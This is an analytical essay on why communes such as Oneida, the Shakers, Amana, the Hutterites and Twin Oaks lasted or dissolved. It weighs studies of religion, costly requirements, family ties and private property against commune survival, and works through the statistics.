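The change left some members much worse off than others. Members now competed for spouses, and mothers became the main carers of children whose fathers had married someone else. Members auctioned off the common furniture. In July 1880, less than a year after the first weddings, the secretary of the business board listed the community's troubles: no effective government, no religious unity, about $60,000 in bank debt, and many members who had stopped working hard because others controlled the profits. Noyes's son Theodore proposed that everyone work four hours a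 day unpaid and earn wages for anything beyond that. Alfred Barron, another member, said privately that he would not pay members a cent in wages but would spend $100,000 to be rid of "the parasite element".

Members of the Oneida Community signed an agreement to divide the property in September 1880, and a company, Oneida Community Limited, took over at the start of 1881. Managers did well from the division. Myron Kinsley received 1,241 shares, while Harriet Worden, an unmarried mother of three of the community's children, received 115 and spent the rest of her working life in the company's factory. Sewell Newhouse, whose animal trap had made the community's fortune, voted against the division and received no shares, though his daughter received 87.

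Coffee argues that the economy was the main cause of Oneida's end, whereas most historians have blamed lost faith and sexual jealousy. Noyes had taught that profit was a mark of God's favour, so the long depression after 1873 damaged his authority as well as the community's finances. Oneida lost $32,393 in 1877 and made only $3,852 in 1878. This explains why people stopped believing in the leadership when they did, but not why the young wanted exclusive marriage, which hard times might as easily have discouraged. Marriage seems to have mattered in its own right, because members kept common property through the worst year and divided it only after they had spouses and children to provide for.

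### The Shakers' shortage of recruits

Dissatisfied Shakers left rather than forcing a vote, and too few recruits replaced them. The Society grew from 1,373 members in 1800 to a peak of 3,842 in 1850, when it had twenty-one villages. By 1920 only twelve villages remained.

The Shakers received no wages, but *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel 2022) reports that they were generally as productive as their neighbours. This finding comes from research by the economists Metin Coşgel and John Murray, who used the American agricultural and manufacturing censuses from 1850 to 1880 to compare Shaker farms and workshops with a random sample of others in the same townships. The Shakers may have stayed productive partly because they did not share everything with everyone. Each village consisted of "Families" of fifty to a hundred people with separate accounts, and some Families were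 much richer than others.

The Shakers struggled because of who joined and who stayed. Murray traced entries and exits in one Shaker Family at New Lebanon, New York, between 1785 and 1882. Recruits increasingly came from large cities, and these recruits were less likely to stay than people from farms and small towns. Men who joined during economic downturns also left sooner. In two western villages, Murray measured literacy by whether people signed Shaker documents with a name or a mark. New members were less literate than both established Shakers and people living nearby. Signatures are a crude measure of skill, but the pattern is consistent with adverse selection in a society that rarely turned anyone away.

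Celibacy made this weakness dangerous. A commune with children can survive some years of poor recruitment, but the Shakers had to replace their whole membership from outside in every generation. They eventually had thousands of acres and too few people to farm them. Frederick Evans, a leading elder, supported a national tax on land partly in the hope that it would relieve the Society of burdensome land it could not bring itself to give up.

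### Amana's vote

The people of Amana came from the Community of True Inspiration, a German sect that began in 1714. They believed that God still spoke through chosen men and women, whom they called *Werkzeuge*, or instruments. For well over a century they held no property in common. In the 1840s persecution and high rents drove them to New York State, where the *Werkzeug* Christian Metz announced, over the objections of some of the richer members, that God wanted them to share everything. They later moved to Iowa and built seven villages. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Community of True Inspiration/Amana Society Timeline* puts the villages' peak population at around 1,800, in the early 1880s.

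The last *Werkzeug* died in 1883, and the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson, also writing in *Communities*, traces much of the later trouble to that loss. Elders took over but had less authority. A few families came to run the main businesses and also hold the seats on the governing council. Members acquired fashionable clothes, bicycles and bathtubs, and the elders read out old warnings against such things. As Henrich's account of belief predicts, the warnings had little effect, because the elders' own households had these things too.

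Andelson describes free riding at Amana, where some members did little work, knowing that the community would feed and house them anyway. Many of the young left, and the Society hired outsiders to make up for the lost labour. The First World War cut off the dye for Amana's printed cotton. In 1923 fire destroyed much of the woollen mill, and the Society had no insurance. The Depression followed, and by the early 1930s the Society was nearly half a million dollars in debt.

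In 1931 Amana's elders asked members to choose whether to return to the austere life of their grandparents or end the communal system. Members chose to keep the church as it was and put the businesses into a joint-stock company, which began operating in June 1932. Adults now had to find jobs, pay taxes and feed their families. In Iowa PBS's *Change in the Amana Society*, a resident recalls that most people of his parents' age had never handled money or heard of a budget.

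The Palimpsest's *Amana — In Transition* (1936), an admiring account from Iowa's state historical society, reports that Amana's new company dismissed about two hundred hired hands, a large number for a community of about 1,500. This saved $60,000 a year, and the company still had barely enough jobs for its members. Members who had needed two hundred outsiders to get the work done could now do it themselves, which suggests that many had been holding back. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the Depression had reduced the amount of work. The same article mentions skilled craftsmen who turned down good wages elsewhere in order to stay. Unequal pay had perhaps made it easier for them to remain among people they had known all their lives.

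### The Farm's monthly bill

The Farm, a commune in Tennessee, changed within a generation. In 1971, about 320 hippies from San Francisco, followers of a teacher named Stephen Gaskin, settled there on 1,750 acres. Gilman and Gilman (1991), in *The Farm, Twenty Years Later*, recount that the settlers spent all their money on the down payment and lived for years in the school buses they had arrived in. They pooled their income and welcomed newcomers, and within a decade they had more than a thousand people to feed.

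Members were overworking the fields to support them, according to ViaNolaVie's *Sustainable living in Tennessee's most notorious commune* (2022). High interest rates made the community's debts harder to repay, and members who were now parents in their thirties had grown tired of poverty and of Gaskin's authority. In 1983 they ended income sharing. Each adult would pay $104 a month towards common expenses and keep the rest of their earnings, and members set up their own businesses. They called this change the Changeover, or sometimes the Exodus, and hundreds left.

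The flat fee gave members a reason to earn more. But somebody who earned nothing still owed $104, so members lost most of the insurance that equal sharing had provided. Those who stayed kept the land in common and their neighbours close by, but they stopped requiring each household to support all the others.

### Two that kept sharing

The Hutterites have grown while holding property in common. About 440 people lived in their American colonies in 1880. In 2019 Tim Miller, a historian of American communes, estimated that some 50,000 lived in about 500 colonies across North America, most of them in Canada. Hutterite women had about ten children each around 1950, and although families have since become smaller, births still supply nearly all new members.

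Dividing a colony relieves rivalry over posts, because the new colony needs its own farm manager, teacher and preacher. Married couples have a private family life and bring up their own children, but they have no separate income or wealth to leave them. Children study the ordinary English curriculum and also attend German school, where they learn religion and the colony's way of life. They join the church only as adults, usually in their twenties, by asking for baptism, and they cannot marry in the colony without it.

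Outside hostility did not break the Hutterite colonies and may have helped them. During the First World War, the American army imprisoned Hutterites who refused to serve, and two of them died. Most of the colonies then moved to Canada. Kesebir's theory suggests that such treatment would bind people together, but it can't explain the decades of safe and prosperous growth that followed.

Twin Oaks, in rural Virginia, has almost none of these advantages. Eight people founded it in 1967, modelling it on the scientifically managed community in *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. It has no common religion or large families, and for most of its history it has had fewer than a hundred adult members. It uses labour credits to discourage free riding. Each member owes a weekly quota of roughly forty hours, and an hour of cooking or child care counts for as much as an hour in the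 community's businesses. In return, members receive housing, food, health care and a small allowance.

Labor credits let members see who has put in the hours without relying on gossip, but they show less about how hard anyone worked. They also offer nothing extra to a programmer who could earn several times as much in Washington, so skilled members still have a reason to leave. Twin Oaks copes by replacing those who go. Kat Kinkade, one of the founders, left too, but she returned at the end of her life and is buried there. Prospective members make a long visit before they apply, which gives the community a chance to turn away those it doubts.

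In WVTF's *Twin Oaks community looks to what's next* (2025), the sociologist Monica Bhatia credits the community's survival partly to its structured government, a system of planners and managers that also came from Skinner's novel. This is plausible, but many communes with constitutions, including New Harmony, have failed. The community is still sharing and recruiting. After an electrical fire in January 2026 left a building where ten members lived unusable, Twin Oaks announced that it had found rooms for all of them and was in no immediate financial danger. It continued to advertise visitor dates that year.

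### Children who did not choose

A commune can select its founding members, who choose to join and usually sacrifice something to do so, but it cannot select the children born there in the same way. These children often do not want to carry on, which Miller considers one of the main reasons why communes meant to be permanent seldom are. He adds that building a community is more exciting than maintaining one, and that young outsiders hesitate to join a group of ageing people. He describes a student who joined a prosperous Catholic order with great fervour but soon left because so few members were her age.

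Murray's Shaker records are firmer evidence than anecdotes. Children came to New Lebanon with their parents, or as orphans and apprentices. Their Shaker upbringing should have made them the most thoroughly trained members, yet they were less likely to stay than people who had joined as adults. Choosing the life seems to have tied people to it more strongly than growing up in it did. However, the Shakers are a harsh test of whether upbringing keeps people in a commune, because young people who stayed had to give up marriage.

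The effect of such losses on a commune's size depends on how many children its members have. If each couple has *c* children and a fraction *s* of them stay, the next generation will be *cs*/2 times the size of the present one. To hold its numbers steady without recruits, a commune must keep all its children if each couple has two, 40 percent if each has five, and 20 percent if each has ten. The Hutterites of 1950 could have lost most of their children and still grown, but they lost very few.

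Adult baptism may be part of the reason, because it lets each generation choose whether to join, much as the founders did. But the choice favors staying, because a twenty-two-year-old who leaves a colony has no savings, often has no high-school diploma, and loses daily contact with nearly everyone he or she knows. Some colonies now teach to the end of high school. If their young people still stay at the old rate, a lack of qualifications was not what kept them there.

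Twin Oaks does not depend on its children to keep the commune going. Miller notes that student housing cooperatives and Buddhist monasteries can last for generations because their residents come and go, so there is no founding generation to replace. Twin Oaks, a secular commune with steady turnover, works in a similar way. It therefore always needs recruits. The same need ruined the Shakers, although Twin Oaks does not ask its recruits to be celibate.

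Not every commune ended because of its second generation. New Harmony closed before its children were old enough to object, and the founders of The Farm ended its communal system themselves.

### Leaving as a stage of growth

Pitzer objects to calling all this failure. In *The Theory of Developmental Communalism* (2019), he restates his theory that communal living is a method movements adopt, often when they are young and vulnerable and need security and solidarity. A movement then faces what he calls double jeopardy. It may stagnate and die, along with its communes, if it treats communal living as an unchangeable commitment. If it adapts, it may flourish, but its communes may become unnecessary.

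Amana fits the theory well. The sect was more than a century old when it adopted common property as a practical way to settle in a new country, and it outlived that arrangement. Hoehnle (2012), in *The Amana Church Society*, looked ahead to the church's three-hundredth anniversary in 2014. In the Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017), the gerontologist Deborah Altus notes that the Amana Society still owns land collectively and that the church still buries people in order of death instead of in family plots. Some historians go further and argue that members gave up common property because their faith was strong and they wanted to save the church from a failing economy. Even so, "growth" overstates what followed. The church went from eleven services a week to one, and Andelson describes modern Amana as no less self-indulgent than the old community was self-denying.

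The theory fits Oneida less well. Noyes's movement aimed at a sinless society and expressed that aim through complex marriage and common property. After 1881 Oneida was a company rather than a commune. The company kept the name, the factories and the great house, where former members could now rent rooms, but not the religion or the marriage system. Coffee reports that within ten years fewer than half of the original members still lived there. The business struggled through the 1890s before it became famous for tableware. Early official histories presented the company as the commune's ultimate success, but one of the writers, Pierrepont Noyes, was the company's chairman.

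The Hutterites pose a different problem for Pitzer's theory. They treat community of goods as a religious duty, which is the commitment he thinks dangerous, yet they have multiplied a hundredfold. Pitzer can reply that they have adapted in other ways, such as using modern machinery, and that he says only that a rigid movement *may* die. But a theory that allows for both outcomes does not help much in predicting which communes will last.

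Pitzer and Altus also count influence as success. New Harmony's former members went on to campaign for public education and women's rights, and Altus found in interviews that people could feel deeply attached to communes they had lived in for only weeks. A short-lived commune could therefore be worthwhile even when its members could not keep their interests merged, as happened at New Harmony.

### What single cases leave undecided

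Using the Shakers' account books and an 1874 survey of all their villages, Murray found that villages that employed more outsiders were less likely to close. Hired workers may have kept ageing villages going. The histories of Oneida and Amana alone could suggest that employing outsiders corrupts a commune, as Coffee comes close to saying, because both relied heavily on hired labour before they gave up sharing. But at Amana, too, hiring may have been a response to members' idleness instead of its cause.

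The contrast between Rapp's New Harmony and Owen's has a similar weakness. The two groups used the same land and buildings, which is rare in such comparisons, but they differed in religion, celibacy, leadership and admission, any of which could explain why the Harmonists lasted longer. At Amana, the loss of the last prophet, the rise of a few families, the fire and the Depression all contributed to the end of communal life in 1932, and their effects can't be separated.

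The choice of cases also introduces bias. Historians study Oneida and the Shakers because both left archives. Miller, who has compiled a database of 3,000 American communes, finds that many fade away and that, by the time anyone notices, nobody can say when they ended.

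## Do costly demands and religion make communes last?

Comparing many communes can show whether the troubles of Oneida or Amana were typical. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter made the best-known comparison when hippie communes were multiplying and people wondered which would survive. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), which she expanded into a book in 1972, she looked for an answer in thirty American communes of the nineteenth century. She counted a commune as a success if it lasted twenty-five years, about one generation, and nine did.

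### Kanter's six processes

Kanter considered members committed when they wanted to do what they had to do for the group, and fully committed when their interests no longer differed from the group's. People can't be ordered to want something, so she looked for practices that might lead them to want it. She called these practices commitment mechanisms and sorted them into six processes.

Sacrifice and investment keep people from leaving. Sacrifice means giving up something enjoyable to belong, as the Shakers gave up sex. Investment means putting in money or work that members can't take back if they leave, as when new members signed over their farms.

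Renunciation and communion attach members to one another. Renunciation means loosening the ties that compete with the group. Oneida did this by breaking up couples, and other communes by settling far from any town. Communion means shared experience that makes people feel part of the group, such as Shaker dancing or the common meals and worship of a Hutterite colony.

Mortification and surrender make members accept the group's authority. Mortification, a word from monastic life, means humbling the private self, as in Oneida's sessions of mutual criticism. Surrender means letting a leader or a higher power decide, as the people of Amana did when they took a *Werkzeug*'s words for God's. The Talking About Organizations podcast's summary of the 1972 book *Commitment and Community* calls surrender "transcendence."

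Kanter found that the communes that lasted were generally the ones that used these practices. She saw a similar pattern among the communes of her own day. Retreat communes, whose members mainly wanted to escape society, were fragile because their members agreed on what they were leaving but not necessarily on rules to live by. Service communes, which hoped to improve society through projects or by example, chose their members more carefully and kept them longer.

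*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) summarises four later objections to Kanter's comparison from Andelson, the anthropologist who studied Amana. Kanter did not ask whether communes adopted these practices in order to build commitment. She counted practices without weighing their strength. She also counted a practice such as celibacy even if a commune kept it for only part of its life. Finally, she compared communes on either side of the twenty-five-year line instead of relating their practices to how long each one lasted.

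The most serious objection is about timing. A commune that lasts eighty years has more time to adopt celibacy or public confession than one that closes after two, so it would adopt more such practices even if they did nothing to help it last. The dividing line also discards information by putting a commune that closed after twenty-four years in the same class as New Harmony.

Of the thirty communes in Kanter's sample, every one that lasted twenty-five years was religious, although she played this down. The sample therefore cannot show whether the same practices would have kept a secular commune going.

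The sociologist John Hall reanalysed Kanter's data in 1988 and found two routes to commitment. One was a shared belief in otherworldly powers, to which members directed their rituals. The other was a shared ethnic background, which Hall thought gave people a ready-made boundary between insiders and outsiders. Several of the longest-lived communes, including the Harmonists and Amana, had both.

Ethnicity may also have kept members from leaving, because a farmer who spoke only German had poorer prospects outside than an English speaker with the same skills. Whatever the mechanism, founders can't easily copy it, because members can't choose to have grown up in the same villages the way they can choose to begin mutual criticism.

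### The gap between religious and secular communes

Larger samples confirmed that religious communes tended to last longer. Stephan and Stephan (1973) examined 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900 and found that 63 percent of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. Robert Hine, who studied seventeen communes in California, found that religious communes lasted an average of twenty years and secular ones ten. In Sosis's 2000 study of 200 communes, the religious ones were more likely to survive at every stage.

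Researchers often express such results as a hazard of dissolution, which is the chance that a commune existing at the start of a year ends during it. If the hazard *h* is constant from year to year, the share of communes that last *n* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the Stephans' figures imply a hazard of about 4.5 percent a year for religious communes and 16 percent for secular ones.

The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge explained the gap by the rewards that communes offer. A secular commune promises a better life on earth, and its members can see whether they have it. A religious commune can promise its main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't disprove the promise. Religion may also settle who is in charge, since people who believe that some of them are closer to God have less reason to fight over the leadership. That kind of authority can run out, as it did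 at Amana.

### Counting the rules of eighty-three communes

Religious communes also tended to demand more of their members, which might be why they lasted. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. They searched the historical record for 22 costly requirements, such as wearing uniform clothing, giving up alcohol, limiting contact with outsiders and surrendering possessions. The religious communes lasted a median of 25 years, compared with 5 for the secular ones.

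Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but additional requirements made no detectable difference in secular communes. This counts against the idea that sacrifice works by deterring free riders or by showing who can be trusted. If it did, the motive behind the sacrifice should not matter much, because a socialist who gives up wine gives up as much as a Baptist does.

In the religious communes, the coefficient for each additional requirement was −0.146. This is a change in the logarithm of the odds of dissolution, so one more requirement was associated with odds about 14 percent lower (*e*<sup>−0.146</sup> ≈ 0.86), and ten more with odds about 77 percent lower (*e*<sup>−1.46</sup> ≈ 0.23). A religious commune with a 5 percent chance of dissolving each year has a 28 percent chance of lasting twenty-five years. If the relationship were causal, ten more requirements would cut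 the yearly chance of dissolving to about 1.2 percent and raise the chance of lasting twenty-five years to 74 percent.

Sosis and Bressler drew on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport to explain why only religious communes benefited from costly demands. Rappaport argued that ritual gives sanctity to statements nobody can check against experience, such as a claim about what God wants, and that this leads people to treat them as beyond question. Rules based on those statements are protected from doubt in the same way. A Shaker who asked why he could not marry was given a religious reason, which a bad year in the commune could not disprove. A secular commune has to justify a ban on meat by its benefits to health, thrift or comradeship, and members can judge whether the ban is delivering any of these.

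Sanctity would also make a sacrifice feel less burdensome to believers than to sceptics, as the signalling theory requires. This explanation fits the result well, but the data don't measure how sacred the members of each commune considered their rules. Other differences between religious and secular communes could produce the same pattern. For example, religious leaders may have enforced their rules better.

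Another result fits poorly with signalling theory. If sacrifice builds trust and drives out free riders, it should prevent both quarrels and bankruptcy. Yet the number of requirements did not predict whether a commune would end through internal dispute or through economic failure. Historians may be unable to separate these causes reliably. In 1880, for instance, Oneida had both quarrelling members and a large bank debt. Sorting 83 communes by the way they ended also leaves few in each group. Still, although the study shows that demanding religious communes lasted longer, it does not show that their members cooperated better, which is the theory's central claim.

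The coding also has a weakness, because Sosis and Bressler recorded a requirement as absent when the sources did not mention it. Suppose two communes each have ten equally strict rules, but one lasts five years and the other fifty. If each rule has a 2 percent chance per year of getting into a document that survives, a historian would expect to find about one of the first commune's rules and about six of the second's. The longer-lived commune would seem much stricter, although its rules were no stricter than the other's.

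Such an error should also affect secular communes, so the absence of any link among them is somewhat reassuring. But half of the secular communes closed within about five years, so their ages varied less and the error would have had less effect. It could therefore explain part of the difference between the two kinds of commune.

### Communes in the 1990s

In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), Bader, Mencken and Parker studied communes that were still operating, using directories published in 1995 and 2000 by the Fellowship for Intentional Community. The Fellowship lists any nonviolent group that lets its members leave. The listings ranged from vegetarians sharing a city loft to Christians farming in the countryside. Groups described themselves, and not all their claims were credible. One centre claimed 5,000 members in a town of 938 people, so the researchers dropped it from the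 analysis of size.

The researchers used directories, newsletters, telephone listings and the internet to find out what had happened to 399 of the 550 communes in their database. They wrote to the last known addresses of the other 151, and 55 replied. This left 454 communes, of which 85, or 19 percent, had disbanded by 2000. Some of the replies explained why. Red Mountain, in California, disbanded when somebody sold the land. The Permanent Agriculture Land Trust closed because personal and family demands had drawn away some key members.

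Religious communes again had a higher survival rate, 86 percent compared with 78 percent for the others. The table shows this result and the earlier ones as yearly hazards, assuming for simplicity that the hazard stays constant.

| Study | Communes | Result for religious and secular communes | Yearly hazard, religious | Yearly hazard, secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Stephan | 143, from 1776 to 1900 | 63% and 17% reached ten years | 4.5% | 16% |
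| Hine | 17, in California | Average life of 20 and 10 years | 5% | 10% |
| Sosis and Bressler | 83, nineteenth century | Median life of 25 and 5 years | 3% | 13% |
| Bader and colleagues | 454, from 1995 to 2000 | 86% and 78% survived five years | 3% | 5% |

Religious communes broke up at much the same rate in every study, and the gap is narrower in the 1990s because secular communes broke up much less often than before. Secular communes may have become more durable, but the change may also reflect how the communes were sampled. The nineteenth-century studies covered communes from their founding, while the 1990s data came from a directory, which mostly lists communes that have already survived for some time. It would have missed most secular communes that collapsed in their first year or two.

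Bader and colleagues then tested whether religion still mattered after controlling for size, year of founding, land ownership, leadership, rural location, income sharing, joining fees and how often members ate together. Missing answers reduced the sample to 233 communes. Three characteristics predicted survival. Communes that owned their land had two and a half times the odds of surviving, each additional year of age raised the odds by 8 percent, and larger communes did better than smaller ones. The difference between religious and secular communes was no longer statistically significant.

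The article misstates the effect of size when it reports that a 1 percent increase in membership made a commune 60 percent more likely to survive. The coefficient of 0.472 applies to the natural logarithm of membership, which rises by one when membership is multiplied by about 2.7. The odds of survival are therefore 60 percent higher for a commune of 27 than for a commune of 10. Doubling membership raises the odds by 39 percent, and increasing it by 1 percent raises them by about half of 1 percent.

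Larger communes lasted longer in these data, even though they should fail sooner under the simplest model of free riding. A commune of eight can lose its only mechanic or cook, while a larger one can usually find somebody else. Success may also make communes larger, because people join those that are doing well and leave those that are not.

### How much of the religion effect disappeared

Bader and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had almost always reached the wrong answer about religion, but their own figures are less decisive. Before they added controls, religious communes had 77 percent higher odds of surviving. With the controls, the estimated odds were still 48 percent higher, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

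Much of that uncertainty comes from the smaller sample. If communes in the regression disbanded at the same rate as the rest, the analysis relied on only about 44 closures to estimate the effects of nine characteristics. With so few closures, the original gap between religious and secular communes would probably not have been statistically significant even without controls.

The controls may also have removed part of religion's effect. Religious communes in the sample were about three and a half years older on average. If religion helped them reach that age, comparing them only with secular communes of the same age would hide some of its benefit. Land ownership, by contrast, put religious communes at a disadvantage, yet they still survived better. Only 37 percent of them owned their land, compared with nearly 58 percent of the others.

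Bader and colleagues' findings do not contradict those of Sosis and Bressler, because they tested different things. Sosis and Bressler found that costly requirements predicted survival among religious communes. Bader and colleagues tested whether having any stated religious path predicted survival, and a commune could have one while asking little of its members. Their nearest measures of strictness were joining fees, income sharing and rural location, none of which had a significant effect. They did not test whether such demands worked better in religious communes than in secular ones.

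The communes also differed. The directories left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the most demanding religious communities. When Rubin and colleagues surveyed communities from the same organisation's list years later, only a few required members to sign over all their property or give up alcohol. If requirements help a commune last only when members hold them sacred, a sample with few strict requirements would show little effect from religion.

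Bader and colleagues could not measure how members felt about one another either. In an earlier study of American communes, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki had asked members whom they loved. Those named by fewer fellow members were more likely to leave, and this predicted departures better than any other single factor. The closest measure of such feelings in the directories was how often members shared meals, which made no significant difference to whether a commune survived.

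### What long life does to the evidence

Strictness and long life could also be linked because communes become stricter as they age. Rules accumulate, and elders who see the young losing interest may write down customs that the founders never needed to put into words. A prosperous commune with many applicants can also demand a lot of them, whereas a failing one has to accept almost anyone willing to join. A researcher could rule this out by recording each commune's rules in its first year and then tracking how long it lasts, but early records are seldom good enough.

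Survivorship can also make age seem to protect communes when it doesn't. Suppose a hundred communes start in the same year. Fifty are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and fifty are fragile, with a 20 percent chance. The average risk in the first year is 11 percent. After ten years, about 41 sturdy communes and 5 fragile ones remain, and the average risk is down to 4 percent, although no commune has become safer. The 8 percent improvement that Bader and colleagues found for each year of age may partly reflect this effect.

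The same sorting can hide differences between religious and secular communes. If most fragile secular communes fail early, those that survive long enough to enter a directory may be nearly as likely to last as the religious ones. A five-year study of established communes would then find only a small difference in survival, even if religion had made a large difference in the early years.

Bader and colleagues could not trace 96 of their 550 communes, and thought many of these had probably folded. If all of them had, the share that disbanded would be 33 percent instead of 19. Nobody knows how many of the 96 were religious, so including them could widen or close the gap between religious and secular communes.

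### Strict and less strict monasteries

Medieval monasteries were all religious and all demanded a great deal of their members, and they could last far longer than any American commune. Benedictine monasteries in southern Germany and Switzerland lasted an average of 463 years, according to one study. Like the Shakers, monks had to recruit new members from outside, but they lived among people who mostly shared their faith and often honoured their way of life.

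*The Diffusion, Survival and Legacy of Medieval Consecrated Life* (Sonntag, 2022) traced 1,981 monasteries of three orders between 900 and 1500. The 1,038 Cluniac houses formed a federation under the abbey of Cluny, whose abbot could not inspect them all. The Cistercians, with 722 abbeys, wanted to restore the strictness of early monastic life. Each abbot was supposed to inspect the houses his own abbey had founded, and all the abbots were expected to meet every year at Cîteaux in Burgundy. The 221 Carthusian houses, whose monks lived partly as hermits, had a reputation for never relaxing their rule.

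The strict Carthusians lost houses fastest, especially in the first years after a house was founded. Sonntag had expected the Cluniacs to have the highest closure rate because their order had the weakest discipline. Cluniac and Cistercian houses survived about equally well for 180 years. After that, the Cluniacs had a lower survival rate, but only because a large abbey at Limoges left the federation with its dependent houses, which Sonntag counted as closures.

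This is evidence against the view that the strictest group lasts longest, but it is weaker than it looks because historians may have recorded short-lived Carthusian houses more completely than those of the other orders. When Sonntag left out every house that closed within its first twenty-five years, the three orders had similar long-term chances of survival. All three also demanded more than nearly any American commune did. Added strictness might help a group that asks for little but not one that already asks for celibacy, obedience and poverty. In Sosis's own model, strictness helps only up to a point, because too many requirements drive believers away.

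Within each order, Sonntag looked for signs that enforcement mattered. Rules may do little good if nobody checks whether monks obey them, and distance made checking harder. Each additional 100 kilometres from Cîteaux raised a Cistercian abbey's closure rate by about 13 percent, after allowing for terrain, nearby towns and competing monasteries. The model predicts that 98 percent of abbeys about 210 kilometres away would survive three hundred years, compared with 93 percent of those about 1,210 kilometres away. Cluniac houses far from Cluny also closed at a higher rate.

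Supervision is only one possible reason. Some of the abbeys far from Burgundy were in Ireland, eastern Europe and the crusader states, where monks faced wars and hostile neighbours. A Cistercian abbey's distance from its mother house should have been a more direct test of supervision, because the mother house's abbot was supposed to visit every year. But this distance made no clear difference once Sonntag excluded the abbeys in Greece and the Middle East. He could find reasons for only about half of the 61 Cistercian closures. Some had clearly internal causes, as at Palazzolo, where debt forced the monks to sell their vestments. Others followed the collapse of crusader rule.

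After the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, many communities of Catholic women gave their members more personal freedom. The sociologist Roger Finke, cited by Sonntag, found that communities which did not support the change had more new members in training on average. This fits the theory that strictness attracts committed people, and the comparison is between communities that kept or relaxed their rules at a known time. But the communities chose for themselves whether to do so, and recruits may have preferred the traditional ones for their doctrine rather than their demands.

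### Whether lasting is the same as succeeding

Rubin and colleagues, like Pitzer, object to measuring success in years, because a commune might achieve its aim and close, or last a century without achieving it. Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* (2024) reports that Dan McKanan of Harvard Divinity School has also argued against concentrating on success or failure.

Rubin and colleagues proposed satisfaction as a better measure. They sent a questionnaire to more than 1,400 communities and received 215 usable responses, usually from one representative per community. Respondents rated thirteen statements about how their community made decisions, and the average score was 6.7 out of 10. Satisfaction was not significantly linked to a community's age, a shared religious background or the number of commitment mechanisms it used from a list of eleven. Communities that had no leader and gave members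 an equal say in decisions scored 0.88 points higher, other things being equal.

That result is less informative than it seems. Several of the thirteen statements were about whether decision-making was fair to everyone or involved everyone, so a community of equals would tend to score well almost by definition. The survey did not measure whether the communities were achieving their aims. It also covered only surviving communities, and the ones with the least satisfied members may already have closed. The full model explained 11 percent of the variation in satisfaction.

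The objection to using longevity as a measure is still sound, especially for modern communes. Of the communes in the 1995 and 2000 directories that answered the question about income sharing, only a quarter required it. The others could survive for decades without having to persuade well-paid members to support the rest.

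## Do communes last longer by abolishing the family and private property?

Giving up marriage or possessions is a far greater sacrifice than giving up a pleasure such as wine, and it also removes something a member might put ahead of the commune. Some researchers think communes have to demand this sacrifice, because attachment to partners, kin and belongings competes with loyalty to the group. Others think communes last by making room for family and private property.

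### The case for abolition

In a commune of 100 people, a couple with two children has four shares in the common fund. If the father keeps back $20 that he owes the fund, his family gains the $20 and loses 80 cents from its shares. A celibate member who did the same would gain $20 and lose 20 cents, so the temptation looks much the same. But the celibate has less to spend the money on. A father can put it towards a child's schooling or leave it to the child when he dies, and common provision never quite removes that wish. Private savings also weaken lock-in, because they can pay for a fresh start elsewhere.

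In Kanter's theory, a commune that loosens people's older ties must give them something new to attach themselves to. Shaker converts, for example, cut ties with their natural families and joined a spiritual family that was supposed to supply the same love and support.

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *Greedy Institutions* (1974) that celibacy and free love serve the same social function in communes, since both stop couples from withdrawing into a private world. On this view, the celibate Shakers and Oneida, which practiced free love, had more in common with each other than with a village of married farmers. Oneida's breakup also fits this view, because its members agreed to divide their property about a year after they began to marry. The founders of the kibbutzim had similar worries about the family when they set up children's houses.

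### The case for making room

A ban on marriage is certain to deter some people from joining, drive out some members, and leave the commune without children of its own, while any gain in loyalty is theoretical.

Family ties may also hold people in place. Suppose a woman would gain 20 by leaving, but values her husband's daily company at 15 and that of her parents and sisters, who also live in the commune, at another 15. She would lose 30 by leaving alone, so she stays. If her husband wants to go too, she would lose only her parents' and sisters' company, worth 15, and the couple will probably leave together. If she valued that company at 25, she would stay even if her husband wanted to go.

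The example suggests that each side may be right about a different stage of a commune's life. In a new commune of unrelated couples, a couple can leave without leaving other relatives behind, so when one partner becomes discontented the commune may lose two workers. After two or three generations of marriage within the group, nearly everyone has parents, cousins and in-laws in the neighbouring houses, and loyalty to kin mostly reinforces loyalty to the commune. Zablocki's finding that people left more often when few fellow members loved them fits either view, since a fellow member can also be a husband or a sister.

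Extensive family ties also carry risks. Relatives can favour one another when filling posts, as a few families did at Amana, and a quarrel between two clans can split a group more deeply than one between two people.

Communes that allow private property may allow only a little. Thies describes two early cases in *The Success of American Communes* (2000). At Ephrata, which German Seventh-Day Baptists founded in Pennsylvania in 1732, celibate brothers and sisters wore rough wool and pulled their own carts instead of using animals. Other members of the sect lived around them, kept ordinary farms and businesses, and relied on the celibate order for religious services. Even Rapp's celibate Harmonists, who otherwise held their property in common, let households keep their own gardens.

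Such a garden can cost the commune very little. If a hundred members share the output of the common fields equally, an hour's work worth $20 brings a member 20 cents there and the full $20 in her garden. The other members lose $19.80 if she would otherwise have spent that hour in the fields, but nothing if she would have spent it sitting on the porch. A commune that can make people turn up for eight hours a day, but can't get much work from them in the evening, therefore has good reason to leave the evenings and a small plot to the household.

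### Forty-three communes and their marriage rules

In *All the Flesh Kindred that Ever I See* (2003), the anthropologist Christoph Brumann tested whether abolishing the family helps communes last. He compared 43 communes from three centuries and classified them by their form of marriage. Fifteen had lasted sixty years or more, and eight of those were celibate. Very few people choose to live without sex or children, so eight is a striking number and seems to support abolishing the family.

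Brumann objects that a commune's closing date can be a poor guide to how long it flourished. He therefore also measured each commune's "active" duration, which ends when membership falls below a third of its peak, and treated anything later as an aftermath.

The Shakers show why this matters, because they fell below a third of their 1850 peak around 1890 but have survived for well over a century since. A third of the peak is about 1,280 members. The sociologist William Bainbridge counted 1,849 Shakers in the original census returns for 1880 and 855 in those for 1900. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Shakers Timeline*, two villages remained in 1959 and two Shakers in 2017.

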